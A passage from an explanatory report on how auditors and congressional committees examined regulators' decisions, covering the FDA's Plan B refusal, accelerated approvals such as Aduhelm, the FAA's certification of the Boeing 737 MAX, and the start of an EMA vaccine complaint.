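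Galson told GAO that in January he had been "90 percent sure" of a refusal, but that he made his final decision only in the last few weeks, after reading everything. Internal emails show that on May 2, four days before he signed the letter, he asked the head of the FDA's paediatric office for help with wording about adolescents' cognitive development. A critic could read this request as a search for reasons to support a decision already made, but the FDA cited it as evidence that Galson was still considering the matter.

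GAO could not resolve the disagreement between these accounts, so it reported what each witness had said. Galson admitted that he was leaning heavily towards refusal months before his staff had finished. The evidence does not show whether anyone had ordered him to refuse.

### What GAO could not or did not examine

GAO disclosed in its methodology appendix that FDA officials had said documentation "was not available" for some communications within the agency. GAO could not determine whether those communications concerned Plan B, but it said it had enough evidence from other documents and interviews. That is convincing for the signatures and votes, but less so for the timing of the decision, which depended on private conversations.

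The minutes also varied in quality. A member of one of the review offices wrote the minutes of the January meeting, and the people present reviewed or agreed to them, so the word "recommended" is some evidence in Galson's favour. Nobody who attended the meetings in the commissioner's office had checked the summaries of those meetings.

GAO could not interview the FDA's two most senior officials, who were best placed to explain whether the commissioner's office had directed the refusal. The commissioner, who left in March 2004, did not answer GAO's written questions but sent a comment saying that the FDA made the decision after he had gone and that his dealings with staff had followed his usual practice. His deputy, who then became acting commissioner, replied through a lawyer that he had agreed with Galson's conclusion but had played no part in the review and had not read the staff's assessments.

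GAO also chose to review only communications inside the FDA and between the FDA and the companies, so it could not have found pressure from elsewhere in the administration, if there was any. It ended its review at the letter of May 2004, although the new owner submitted a revised application that July and the FDA was still delaying a decision when GAO published its report in November 2005.

### The FDA's objections

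The FDA disputed three of the four findings. It argued that the head of the drug centre was responsible for every decision there and regularly took part in controversial ones. GAO accepted this for high-profile decisions in general but said such involvement was unusual for over-the-counter applications. It added that Galson had announced the change of decision-maker before the reviewers finished.

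On timing, the FDA argued that officials normally discuss several options, and that no decision exists until a letter records it. GAO replied that it had reported conflicting accounts and had not asserted that managers decided early. The FDA's definition favors the agency, because nobody can show that managers decided too soon if a decision exists only once someone signs the letter.

The FDA's best objection was to GAO's claim that Galson's reasoning was novel. Reviewers of over-the-counter drugs always consider behaviour, such as whether buyers can diagnose themselves, and the company's own study had asked about condom use. GAO rewrote the passage more precisely, explaining that the new element was treating adolescents of different ages differently because of their cognitive maturity. Galson had told GAO that this was unprecedented for an over-the-counter application.

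GAO also changed its wording about the missing signatures. Its draft said three directors had "refused to sign", but the FDA replied that nobody had asked them to. The final version says they did not sign, although one director had told GAO she was offered the letter and refused.

The FDA also complained about how it had to review the draft. Its staff had to read it in a room with a GAO representative, without copying passages or making telephone calls, and then write their comments from notes and memory. Such restrictions help prevent leaks but make it harder for an agency to correct an auditor's mistakes.

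### The inspector general's 24 drugs

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it changes a measure, such as tumour size, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients live longer or feel better. Neither the law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely", so an auditor has no clear threshold to check a decision against.

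The FDA granted Aduhelm accelerated approval in June 2021. The consumer group Public Citizen (2020) had complained to the inspector general about the agency's close collaboration with Biogen, the drug's manufacturer. The inspector general announced a review in August 2021, after the news site STAT reported back-channel contacts between the agency and Biogen, according to RAPS's *HHS OIG to review FDA's use of accelerated approval*. Ivan Troy of the inspector general's office told Federal News Network that the question was whether Aduhelm was typical of accelerated approvals or an outlier.

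In its published plan, *Review of the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, HHS OIG said it would determine whether the FDA had complied with its own policies, but would not judge whether the approvals were scientifically appropriate. The finished report was narrower, and OIG described it as "not a compliance review".

The FDA's drug centre had given accelerated approval to 278 drugs since 1992. HHS OIG deliberately chose ten that people it interviewed had identified as concerning. It then drew 14 at random from the other 268, seven of them for cancer and seven for other conditions. For each of the 24, it read the administrative file, in which FDA staff must document the basis for a decision, and the papers of any advisory committee. It looked for three kinds of departure from normal practice:

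- The FDA relied on an analysis that the company's original plan had not included.
- FDA reviewers or outside advisers objected to the approval.
- The FDA's meetings with the company were unusual or poorly documented.

The original plan matters because a trial produces many measurements, and someone who chooses among them after seeing the results can pick one that looks good by chance.

### Aduhelm, Exondys 51 and Makena

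HHS OIG raised concerns about three drugs. Biogen tested one of them, Aduhelm, in two trials of identical design and stopped both early because the drug seemed unlikely to slow patients' mental decline. The remaining data later showed that one trial had succeeded and the other had not. Biogen applied for ordinary approval. When that looked unlikely, the FDA turned to the drug's ability to clear amyloid plaques from the brain, a measure the original analysis plan had not used for this purpose.

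The FDA's statisticians opposed any approval of Aduhelm. Some other reviewers thought it deserved ordinary approval, and the head of the drug centre and two other directors favoured accelerated approval. Ten of the 11 outside advisers had voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA never asked the advisers about accelerated approval, and three of them resigned in protest after the agency granted it.

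Exondys 51 treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, first tried to show that patients could move better. The FDA judged the data unreliable and told the company to look instead at levels of a protein called dystrophin. The reviewers concluded that the increase in dystrophin was too small to predict any benefit. The head of the drug centre disagreed and decided to approve the drug, partly out of fear that Sarepta would run out of money for further research. The director of the office leading the review formally disputed the decision, but the commissioner upheld it.

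The outside advisers had narrowly opposed Exondys 51. HHS OIG reported their vote as 8 to 6 in its main text, but in an endnote it gave the official tally as 8 to 5 and noted that one opponent said he had pressed the wrong button. Correcting his vote would make the tally 7 to 6.

Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, raised milder concerns. Reviewers doubted the trial and its measure of success, which was a fall in births before a certain week of pregnancy. The manufacturer filed a formal dispute, and all the reviewers supported approval only after three rounds of review. Their support depended on the company's promise to answer the remaining questions in a later trial. That trial failed in 2019, and the FDA withdrew the drug in 2023. Biogen stopped selling Aduhelm in 2024. Exondys 51 was still on sale at the time of the inspector general's report, although its confirmatory trial was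 years late.

### What Congress found about Aduhelm

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce had already investigated Aduhelm for 18 months. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), drew on more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and Biogen, including Biogen's board papers and an unpublished internal FDA review.

Democrats chaired both committees, and the report uses harsher language than an auditor would. One heading describes the FDA's process as "rife with irregularities". But much of the evidence came from the FDA itself. Its internal reviewers finished their review on May 30, 2021, eight days before the approval. They found that the collaboration with Biogen "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that FDA staff had not consistently archived meeting records. They found nothing inappropriate in the contacts before Biogen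 applied. HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm* reports that Biogen quoted this conclusion in its defence.

The House committees also learned how the FDA had presented the drug to its outside advisers. The agency and the company normally write separate briefing papers for an advisory meeting. For Aduhelm, the FDA's neuroscience office and Biogen wrote a joint one over several months. In October 2020 the FDA asked Biogen to move a paragraph into the company's section, though the agency had drafted it. The FDA's statisticians, who doubted the evidence, first saw the draft two or three days before their comments were due. The internal review found the joint document inappropriate because the agency's own offices disagreed.

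Other findings came from Biogen's papers. The trials had enrolled only people in the early stages of Alzheimer's, but the FDA suggested approving the drug for the disease in general. Biogen's planners worried that this would go beyond the evidence and damage the company's credibility. The company apparently never told the FDA about these doubts, and wrote in an internal document that it had "NO plan to push back". An auditor who read only the FDA's records would have missed them.

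### Thirteen meetings or more than 40?

HHS OIG found 13 meetings between the FDA and Biogen in the administrative file, whereas the House committees reported at least 40. The figures are compatible because they cover different periods and records.

| Number | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Meetings documented in the FDA's administrative file | All periods covered by the file | HHS OIG |
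| 5 | Those of the 13 held while the FDA and Biogen were analysing the trial data together | July 2019 to July 2020 | HHS OIG |
| At least 40 | Meetings of the joint working group, as given in the report's summary | About the same year | House committees |
| At least 52 | Meetings of the joint working group, as counted in the body of the report | About the same year | House committees |
| 66 | Other calls and substantive email exchanges | About the same year | House committees |

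The fair comparison is therefore between five meetings and at least 40, or 52 on the more detailed count. The House committees' count of 52 includes 45 meetings attended by the lead official on each side and seven that neither attended. The 66 other contacts bring the total to 118, consistent with the report's headline figure of "at least 115".

An appendix to the inspector general's report lists only eight meetings for Aduhelm, and HHS OIG did not explain the difference. The appendix probably leaves out one kind of record, because its figures for all 24 drugs add up to 112 meetings, while the main text gives a total of 152.

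The file had records of so few of the meetings because the working group met outside the FDA's formal meeting process. Biogen kept the records and emailed them to the agency, whose staff did not put all of them into the official archive before the approval. The House committees asked the FDA and Biogen each for a list of their contacts with each other, then combined the lists. They found at least four working-group meetings for which the FDA could produce no record. For the 66 other contacts, they found scheduling emails but no official account of what anyone said.

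### Why the file alone is not enough

An auditor who has only the file cannot tell that an unrecorded meeting took place. HHS OIG knew that Aduhelm's file was incomplete because Congress had already counted the meetings from other records. It acknowledged in an endnote that it could not tell whether the other 23 files were also missing records of meetings. Its appendix lists no meetings for three of those drugs, but the FDA may never have met the companies, or nobody may have kept the minutes.

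This weakens the comparison between Aduhelm and the other drugs. The inspector general criticised only Aduhelm's records for omitting meetings, but nobody had investigated the other drugs closely enough to find such omissions. The other files also had some gaps. Across all 24 drugs, about a quarter of the 152 meetings appeared only as passing references, without minutes or a summary. Those gaps were visible because someone had mentioned the meetings in the files.

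Relying on the file also favours officials who settle disagreements by telephone over those who write candid memos. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA keep better records of meetings. The FDA agreed, but it rejected a second recommendation that a council of senior officials advise on certain applications.

When a file is incomplete, an auditor can question witnesses and obtain the company's records. GAO learned of the alleged December 2003 conversations about Plan B from interviews. An inspector general can subpoena a company's papers, but HHS OIG listed only the FDA's files and the advisory committee documents as evidence about the 24 drugs. It interviewed people outside the review to decide which drugs to include, but did not list interviews with the FDA's reviewers among its sources.

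There was a practical reason for this. The House investigation needed half a million pages to examine the approval, pricing and marketing of one drug, Aduhelm, and nobody could do the same for 24 drugs going back to 1992. Even with those pages, the House committees could not establish who at the FDA had proposed Aduhelm's broad approval, or how many times the agency and Biogen had spoken.

### Was Aduhelm an outlier?

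Many readers took the inspector general's report as reassurance. Axios (2025) wrote that the result suggested problems "do not permeate all the approvals". Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* reported that Aduhelm was "generally an outlier". BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) reported that the review had found no systemic problems. HHS OIG itself called the three drugs outliers.

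The proportion in the report's title, three of 24, is not an estimate of how often accelerated approvals go wrong. All three drugs were among the ten that HHS OIG chose because people were already worried about them. Only the 14 drugs chosen at random can be used to draw conclusions about the remaining 268, and HHS OIG raised concerns about none of the 14.

Finding no problems in 14 drugs is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a proportion *p* of the 268 drugs had problems that the inspector general would have noticed, the chance that a random sample of 14 would miss all of them is about (1 − *p*)^14. If one drug in ten had such problems, that chance would be 0.9^14, or about 23 percent.

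The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean sample falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^14 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 0.193

The sample is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 19 percent, or roughly 50 of the 268 drugs. Troy asked whether Aduhelm was the norm, and the sample indicates that it was not. If half of the approvals had shown similar problems, the chance of drawing 14 clean ones would have been about one in 16,000. But if nearly a fifth of approvals had such problems, Aduhelm would not obviously be an outlier.

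The figure is approximate because the sample appears to have been deliberately split evenly between cancer and other drugs, even though most accelerated approvals were for cancer. None of the three drugs that raised concerns was for cancer, so the most relevant evidence comes from the seven randomly chosen drugs for other conditions. For a clean sample of seven, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 35 percent.

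The bound also holds only if the inspector general classified every drug correctly. In two cases from the 1990s, the files did not contain enough information to show whether the company had followed its original plan, yet HHS OIG counted both drugs among the 21 that raised no concerns. It also wrote that outside advisers had supported all the drugs among the 21 that went before a committee, but its appendix shows that advisers did not support mafenide, a treatment for bacterial infection. The report does not identify which drugs were in the random group. If mafenide was one of them and should have counted as a concern, the upper bound for the whole group would rise from 19 percent to about 30 percent.

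Three of the other drugs that passed were also for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had approved them after Exondys 51, using the same protein as evidence and citing the earlier decision. It approved the first of them only after Sarepta won an appeal. A reviewer of another found no clear evidence that its effect on the protein met the legal standard, but felt bound by the earlier approvals. HHS OIG reported all this but counted the three drugs as free of disagreement. By then the Exondys 51 decision had become part of the FDA's normal practice, so comparing later approvals with that practice could no longer reveal a problem.

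## What did auditors find about the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX?

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two crashes, the second in March 2019, killed 346 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general and two committees of Congress then examined records that the FAA and Boeing had kept confidential. They agreed about most of what had gone wrong. The FAA's file contained only part of the evidence, and much of the rest came from Boeing's papers, interviews and whistleblowers.

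### The software and the two crashes

The MAX was the 12th variant of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some flight conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail and push the nose down without a command from the pilots, most of whom did not know it existed. MCAS used readings from one of two sensors on the fuselage that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

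The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a single bad sensor brought down each aircraft. A mechanic replaced a sensor on a Lion Air jet in Indonesia in October 2018. On the jet's next flight, false readings triggered MCAS, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not write in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day, October 29, MCAS activated more than 20 times as another crew tried to counteract it. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard.

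On March 10, 2019, false readings triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Under delegated certification, Boeing employees did most of the work of showing that the MAX met the rules. The current system, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2009 and relies on a unit of company staff who are supposed to act as the FAA would. The company must give them enough time and authority, and protect them from pressure by colleagues who want the aircraft finished.

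Gates (2021) reported in the Seattle Times article *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 47, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers. The FAA could keep any item for its own review. But with about 60 Boeing delegates for each of those 25 specialists, it had to choose carefully, and it depended on Boeing to explain which items were new or risky.

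### What the FAA knew about MCAS, and when

Nine days after the Ethiopian crash, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao asked the inspector general for a factual history of the certification. Several members of Congress made similar requests. In June, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020) produced a timeline from Boeing's application in January 2012 to the second crash. It made no recommendations.

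Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification of the 737's existing speed trim system, with limited range and use. MCAS was therefore "not an area of emphasis" in the FAA's review, according to The National. The FAA had at first reserved the right to do its own review of the system, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

During test flights in 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to push the nose down in some conditions, but did not submit certification documents to the FAA describing the change. FAA staff told the auditors that they had made key decisions about MCAS without knowing about the change. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that some of the final flight tests in late 2016 used the older, weaker version because Boeing was still updating the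 software.

The FAA made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash. Several of its certification engineers told the inspector general that no one had fully explained to them how the system worked before then.

The auditors relied heavily on interviews for these findings. As with the unrecorded meetings about Aduhelm, an auditor could not have found the problem from the file alone, because in 2017 it consistently described the system as mild.

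The inspector general later found that the FAA pilots who flew the MAX in tests in the summer of 2016 knew about the new version, and that Boeing had mentioned it in briefings to various FAA staff while playing down its importance. Boeing therefore did not hide the change from the whole agency, but the engineers who needed the information did not receive it.

### "Followed the established certification process"

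The DOT Office of Inspector General completed a full audit in February 2021. It concluded that the FAA and Boeing "followed the established certification process" for the MAX, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS among the FAA's engineers. It gave four main reasons for the misunderstanding.

The FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in an old design. When a manufacturer updates an existing model, the agency concentrates on the significant changes and relies on the manufacturer to identify them. Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. In effect, Boeing had a large say in how thorough the review would be, even though it would benefit from a light one.

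The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The danger from a false activation depended on how quickly pilots noticed and corrected it. Gates reports that the assessment Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA drafted an internal report on what had gone wrong with the assessment. The draft concluded that Boeing's information had been so unclear and incomplete that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood how MCAS worked or how it might interact with other systems. FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, and they never finalised it because they "considered it overtaken by events".

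Even an expert who read everything Boeing submitted could have missed the danger, because the submissions did not explain it. This is the audit's most worrying finding for anyone who hopes to rely on auditors with full access, since access to the regulator's file is only as useful as the information the company put into it.

The third reason was poor communication between Boeing and the FAA and within the agency. The fourth was that the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were not independent enough. The inspector general cited documented cases of Boeing managers pressing them to find that something complied with the rules without enough time to review it. The auditors described the FAA's own engineers as working in a culture driven by certification schedules. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, but the inspector general's public summary still lists two as open.

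The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA "followed the established certification process," but that finding is badly misleading on its own. The audit was useful because it also examined whether the rules could have caught the problem. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took that as an argument for changing the regulations, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice in less than five months. The inspector general's findings support both the claim of compliance and the committee's response.

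After the crashes, the inspector general also knew which system to examine. The same office had already been looking into Boeing's delegated unit while the FAA was certifying the MAX. It found evidence of undue pressure on the unit's members and doubts about the FAA's oversight, but no problems directly related to the new aircraft, according to Insurance Journal. So an audit body with wide legal access had found the general weakness years before the crashes without finding MCAS. This is not surprising, given the number of systems on an airliner, but it suggests that routine audits are better at detecting a badly run review than a specific fatal mistake.

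### What Boeing's papers added

The House committee investigated for 18 months and held five public hearings. Its staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, conducted about two dozen official interviews, and heard from many whistleblowers. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the final report, published in September 2020. They used stronger language than the inspector general did, accusing Boeing of a "culture of concealment" and the FAA of serving the company it regulated. The committee published many of the documents, so readers can judge many of the accusations for themselves.

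The inspector general's timeline showed how Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA, and Boeing's papers helped to explain why. Minutes of an internal meeting in June 2013 recorded a warning that if Boeing emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". Employees therefore planned to describe it as an addition to the speed trim system. A Boeing delegate who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed with the plan, and the committee had no evidence that this person told the agency.

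The papers also describe a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's delegates knew about the test result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. It acknowledged that Boeing was not required to share the result with the FAA or with Boeing's customers.

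Other delegates noticed the flaws that later proved central. In 2015 one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, as it did on both fatal flights. Delegation had therefore given people with the right expertise enough access to the design to see the problem, but it failed because their concerns stayed inside Boeing and did not lead to an adequate change.

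In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved the redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee said it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request. Its staff had Boeing's emails and interviews with both managers but could not establish intent.

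One of the best-known figures in the report came from a whistleblower, who supplied the results of a survey Boeing ran of its delegates in 2016, during the busiest period of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and the survey was not a study of MCAS. Still, the inspector general's separate findings about pressure make the survey results hard to dismiss.

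The committee also accused FAA managers of overruling their technical experts at Boeing's request, including in a case about lightning protection on a different aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's own safety staff from February 2020, 43 percent of respondents said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49 percent did not expect it to address safety concerns or incidents. In February 2021, the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said the inspector general's findings mirrored the failures the committee had found, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (2021).

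### The FAA's estimate of further crashes

At a hearing in December 2019, the House committee also released a risk analysis that the FAA had made between the two crashes. The agency uses a method called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) to estimate how many accidents a known defect would cause if nobody corrected it. Its analysis of the MAX, dated December 3, 2018, estimated about 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The committee examined the analysis again in its final report.

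The FAA let the MAX keep flying after making this estimate. In the agency's defence, the figure was for MCAS left unchanged for decades, which nobody intended. The FAA had already ordered airlines to remind pilots how to respond when the stabiliser moved unexpectedly, and Boeing was working on new software. The question was whether the reminder would make the aircraft safe enough until the software was ready.

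The second crash came 97 days after the date of the estimate. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 45 years, there would be one every three years on average. Treating them as independent random events, the chance of at least one within 97 days would be:

1 − e^(−97/1095) ≈ 0.085, or about 8 percent

The real chance implied by the estimate would have been even lower, because airlines had received only a small part of the eventual fleet by then. One crash cannot prove that an estimate was wrong, and the FAA may have been unlucky, but it may also have underestimated a risk that already looked unacceptable. The National Academies later reviewed the method. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* lists insufficient training and expertise, and limited public access to the FAA's guidance on using the method, among the deficiencies they identified.

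The inspector general examined the same period in another report and again found that the FAA had broadly followed its procedures. HSToday reports that the agency's steps after the accidents were consistent with its process for assessing risk. But FAA engineers had quickly noticed similarities between the crashes and called for an immediate grounding after the second. According to AVweb, the inspector general found that officials at headquarters and in the Seattle certification office decided against it.

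### A disputed simulator test

Whistleblowers were even more important to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It published its report in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. Under its Republican chair, Roger Wicker, the committee investigated aviation safety in general, and 57 whistleblowers contributed. Its staff reviewed only about 13,000 pages of documents, and the FAA let them interview ten of the 21 employees they asked for.

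The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced at least one official simulator test during the recertification. The test was meant to measure how quickly pilots reacted when MCAS failed. A whistleblower said Boeing staff reminded the pilots beforehand which switch to use. That would have defeated the purpose of the test, because an airline crew would get no such reminder. The committee added that at least one FAA test pilot appeared to have been complicit.

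One whistleblower had also run an informal experiment in a simulator. Three crews faced an unexpected movement of the stabiliser and took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify the problem, while Boeing had assumed it would take four. All three crews recovered the aircraft, but they needed between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting the problem.

The experiment provides little evidence about the redesigned MAX because it used only three crews and a simulator of the previous generation of the 737, which did not have MCAS. But its result is consistent with Boeing's own 2012 test, which the House committee had found in the company's papers, and adds to the evidence that four seconds was optimistic.

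The FAA replied that the Senate report contained a number of unsubstantiated allegations. It said that it had conducted a thorough review alongside foreign regulators and was confident that the required design changes had addressed the problems behind the two crashes. Even if the recertification reached the right result, that would not excuse coaching during a test. The committee could not settle the matter, and blamed slow and incomplete answers from the FAA, some of them due to ongoing criminal investigations. It also suspected FAA leaders of obstructing the inspector general's work.

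### Which evidence could an inspector general have published?

An inspector general could have obtained nearly all of this evidence, but commercial secrecy would probably have prevented the release of Boeing's internal emails and test results.

| Finding | Main evidence | Could an inspector general have published it? |
|---|---|---|
| FAA engineers did not understand MCAS until after the first crash | Interviews with FAA staff | Yes, and the inspector general did |
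| Boeing's safety assessment was too incomplete for an outsider to follow | An unfinished FAA report | Yes, and the inspector general did |
| Boeing planned to play down MCAS as a new function | Boeing's minutes and emails | Perhaps the gist, but probably not the documents without Boeing's consent |
| A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | Boeing's engineering papers | Perhaps the gist, but probably not the documents without Boeing's consent |
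| Many Boeing delegates perceived undue pressure | A Boeing survey from a whistleblower | Perhaps the gist, but probably not the survey without Boeing's consent |
| The FAA expected about 15 more crashes if nobody fixed MCAS | An internal FAA analysis | Probably, if the report left out any confidential Boeing data |
| Boeing influenced a simulator test | Whistleblowers' accounts | Yes, as an allegation, though an auditor would want corroboration |

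The House committee's freedom to publish mattered most when it quoted Boeing directly. If an inspector general had written that Boeing presented MCAS in a way that reduced scrutiny, Boeing could have answered that it had described the system accurately, and readers would have had to choose whom to believe. The committee printed the email summarising the 2013 meeting, so readers could see that employees had discussed the effect on certification and training.

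Whistleblowers also helped by telling investigators what to ask for. A committee can subpoena a survey only if it knows the survey exists or writes a request broad enough to include it. Whistleblowers would help even an auditor with unlimited access, since nobody can read 600,000 pages with equal care.

The House committee did not publish everything it relied on. The footnotes to its report often link to the documents cited, but some documents are listed only as on file with the committee. These include the draft survey of FAA staff and a 2012 Boeing presentation about cutting 2,000 hours of work on testing the MAX's electronics. The public must trust the committee's staff about these documents much as it would trust an auditor, except that the staff work for politicians.

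### The FAA's oversight of Boeing since 2024

After the crashes, the FAA took back the task of issuing some of Boeing's airworthiness certificates, which each new aircraft needs before delivery even if its design is already approved. FAA inspectors began issuing all of these certificates for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. But Boeing's factories continued to have problems. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after takeoff, about two months after Boeing had delivered the aircraft.

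In 2021 and 2022, congressional leaders had already asked the inspector general to examine the FAA's oversight of production. The DOT Office of Inspector General published the results in October 2024 in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), whose full title includes the words "are not effective".

The FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers over three years, far more than the 54 its policy required. But final assembly alone involved more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787, and the inspectors had no structured plan for covering them. They mostly chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They rarely visited outside the first shift on weekdays, so they could not see work that Boeing did only at other times.

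The FAA's database recorded which process an inspector had checked only if the inspector found something wrong. The agency knew the number of failures but not the number of checks, so it could not calculate how often Boeing's processes failed. It also could not tell which processes nobody had checked. Boeing had data on where its workers most often had to redo or replace something on the 787. This data would have helped the FAA choose what to inspect, but the inspectors had not asked for it when they assessed the risks at the 787 factory.

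The 2024 audit also revisited the pressure on Boeing's delegates. The FAA had issued guidance on reporting interference but had not required Boeing to provide enough detail about the allegations. Changes to the FAA's own review process had also delayed their resolution. FAA managers began a request to give Boeing's unit more functions without knowing that the agency was still investigating allegations of undue pressure there. The inspector general made 16 recommendations, and Flying's *DOT Audit* reports that the FAA agreed with them.

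The inspector general criticized the FAA for having no criteria for deciding when to return authority to Boeing. In September 2025 the agency began a trial in which its inspectors and Boeing's delegates issued airworthiness certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA announced that the two groups were making similar findings and that Boeing could resume certifying all its new MAX and 787 aircraft, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

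Such a comparison is much better evidence than a general impression that Boeing had improved. But both groups could miss the same defects. Boeing's delegates also knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, so similar results during the trial do not guarantee similar results once those inspectors have moved on to other work. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

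An audit published in April 2026 reached a conclusion about a safety device in the MAX's engines much like the one about MCAS. The device protects a damaged engine from heavy vibration, but it can also release oil into the system that supplies air to the cockpit and cabin. After bird strikes in March and December 2023, smoke entered two Southwest Airlines aircraft, both of which landed safely. One group at the FAA wanted airlines to change their takeoff procedures until Boeing and the engine's manufacturer had a permanent solution. Another argued that new procedures would add to pilots' workload and create new risks. The second group had the final say and decided against the change.

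The title of the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events* again reports compliance first, then adds that "further assessment is warranted". The inspector general found that the review board with the final say had not addressed all the concerns of the FAA's accident investigators, who thought the agency's method of assessing the risk relied too much on human judgement and might not be cautious enough. The FAA accepted the recommendations but defended the board as effective, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The companies expect to finish a software fix in 2026, but installing it on every affected aircraft could take until mid-2028.

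The inspector general did not decide which group was right about the takeoff procedures. Publishing the disagreement was still useful because airlines and pilots could learn, while the aircraft were still flying with the fault, that the FAA's own specialists had been divided. Most of the comparable evidence about MCAS came out only after fatal crashes.

In November 2026 the inspector general opened another audit, this one examining how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in the United States and abroad. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* notes that the office last audited supplier oversight in 2008.

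## What have European bodies been able to check at the EMA?

The European Ombudsman and the European Court of Auditors have examined the EMA's confidential files in depth, but neither would say whether a scientific assessment was right. The Ombudsman obtained the agency's unredacted internal reports on a disputed vaccine review, and in other cases compared redacted documents with the originals. The Court of Auditors reviewed experts' declarations of interest.

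### The complaint about HPV vaccines

Human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccines prevent infections that can cause cervical cancer. In July 2015, at Denmark's request, the European Commission asked the EMA whether the vaccines could cause complex regional pain syndrome (CRPS) or postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS). CRPS is a chronic pain condition of the limbs. POTS makes the heart race after a person sits or stands up, and can cause dizziness and fainting. Louise Brinth, a doctor in Copenhagen, had published articles suggesting a link to the vaccines.

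The EMA's safety committee consists mainly of experts nominated by national governments. Its members from Britain, Sweden and Belgium led the assessment, with advice from a group of outside vaccine experts. In November 2015 the committee concluded unanimously that the evidence did not support a causal link, and the agency published a 40-page report. The EMA's main medicines committee and the World Health Organization's advisers on vaccine safety agreed with the conclusion.

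Brinth and four others complained to the EMA and then, in October 2016, to the Ombudsman. They included Peter Gøtzsche, who directed the medical research group the Nordic Cochrane Centre, and Margrete Auken, a member of the European Parliament. They had a leaked, unredacted copy of a 256-page internal briefing for the EMA's experts. In *Complaint to the European ombudsman over maladministration at the European Medicines Agency*, Gøtzsche, Jørgensen and colleagues (2016) argued that the published report hid considerable disagreement among those experts and relied too heavily on the manufacturers. They said they were challenging the agency's conduct, not whether the vaccines did more good than harm. But several of their 19 points were scientific, and in one they accused the EMA of "outright scientific misconduct".

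### Was the examination "complete and independent"?

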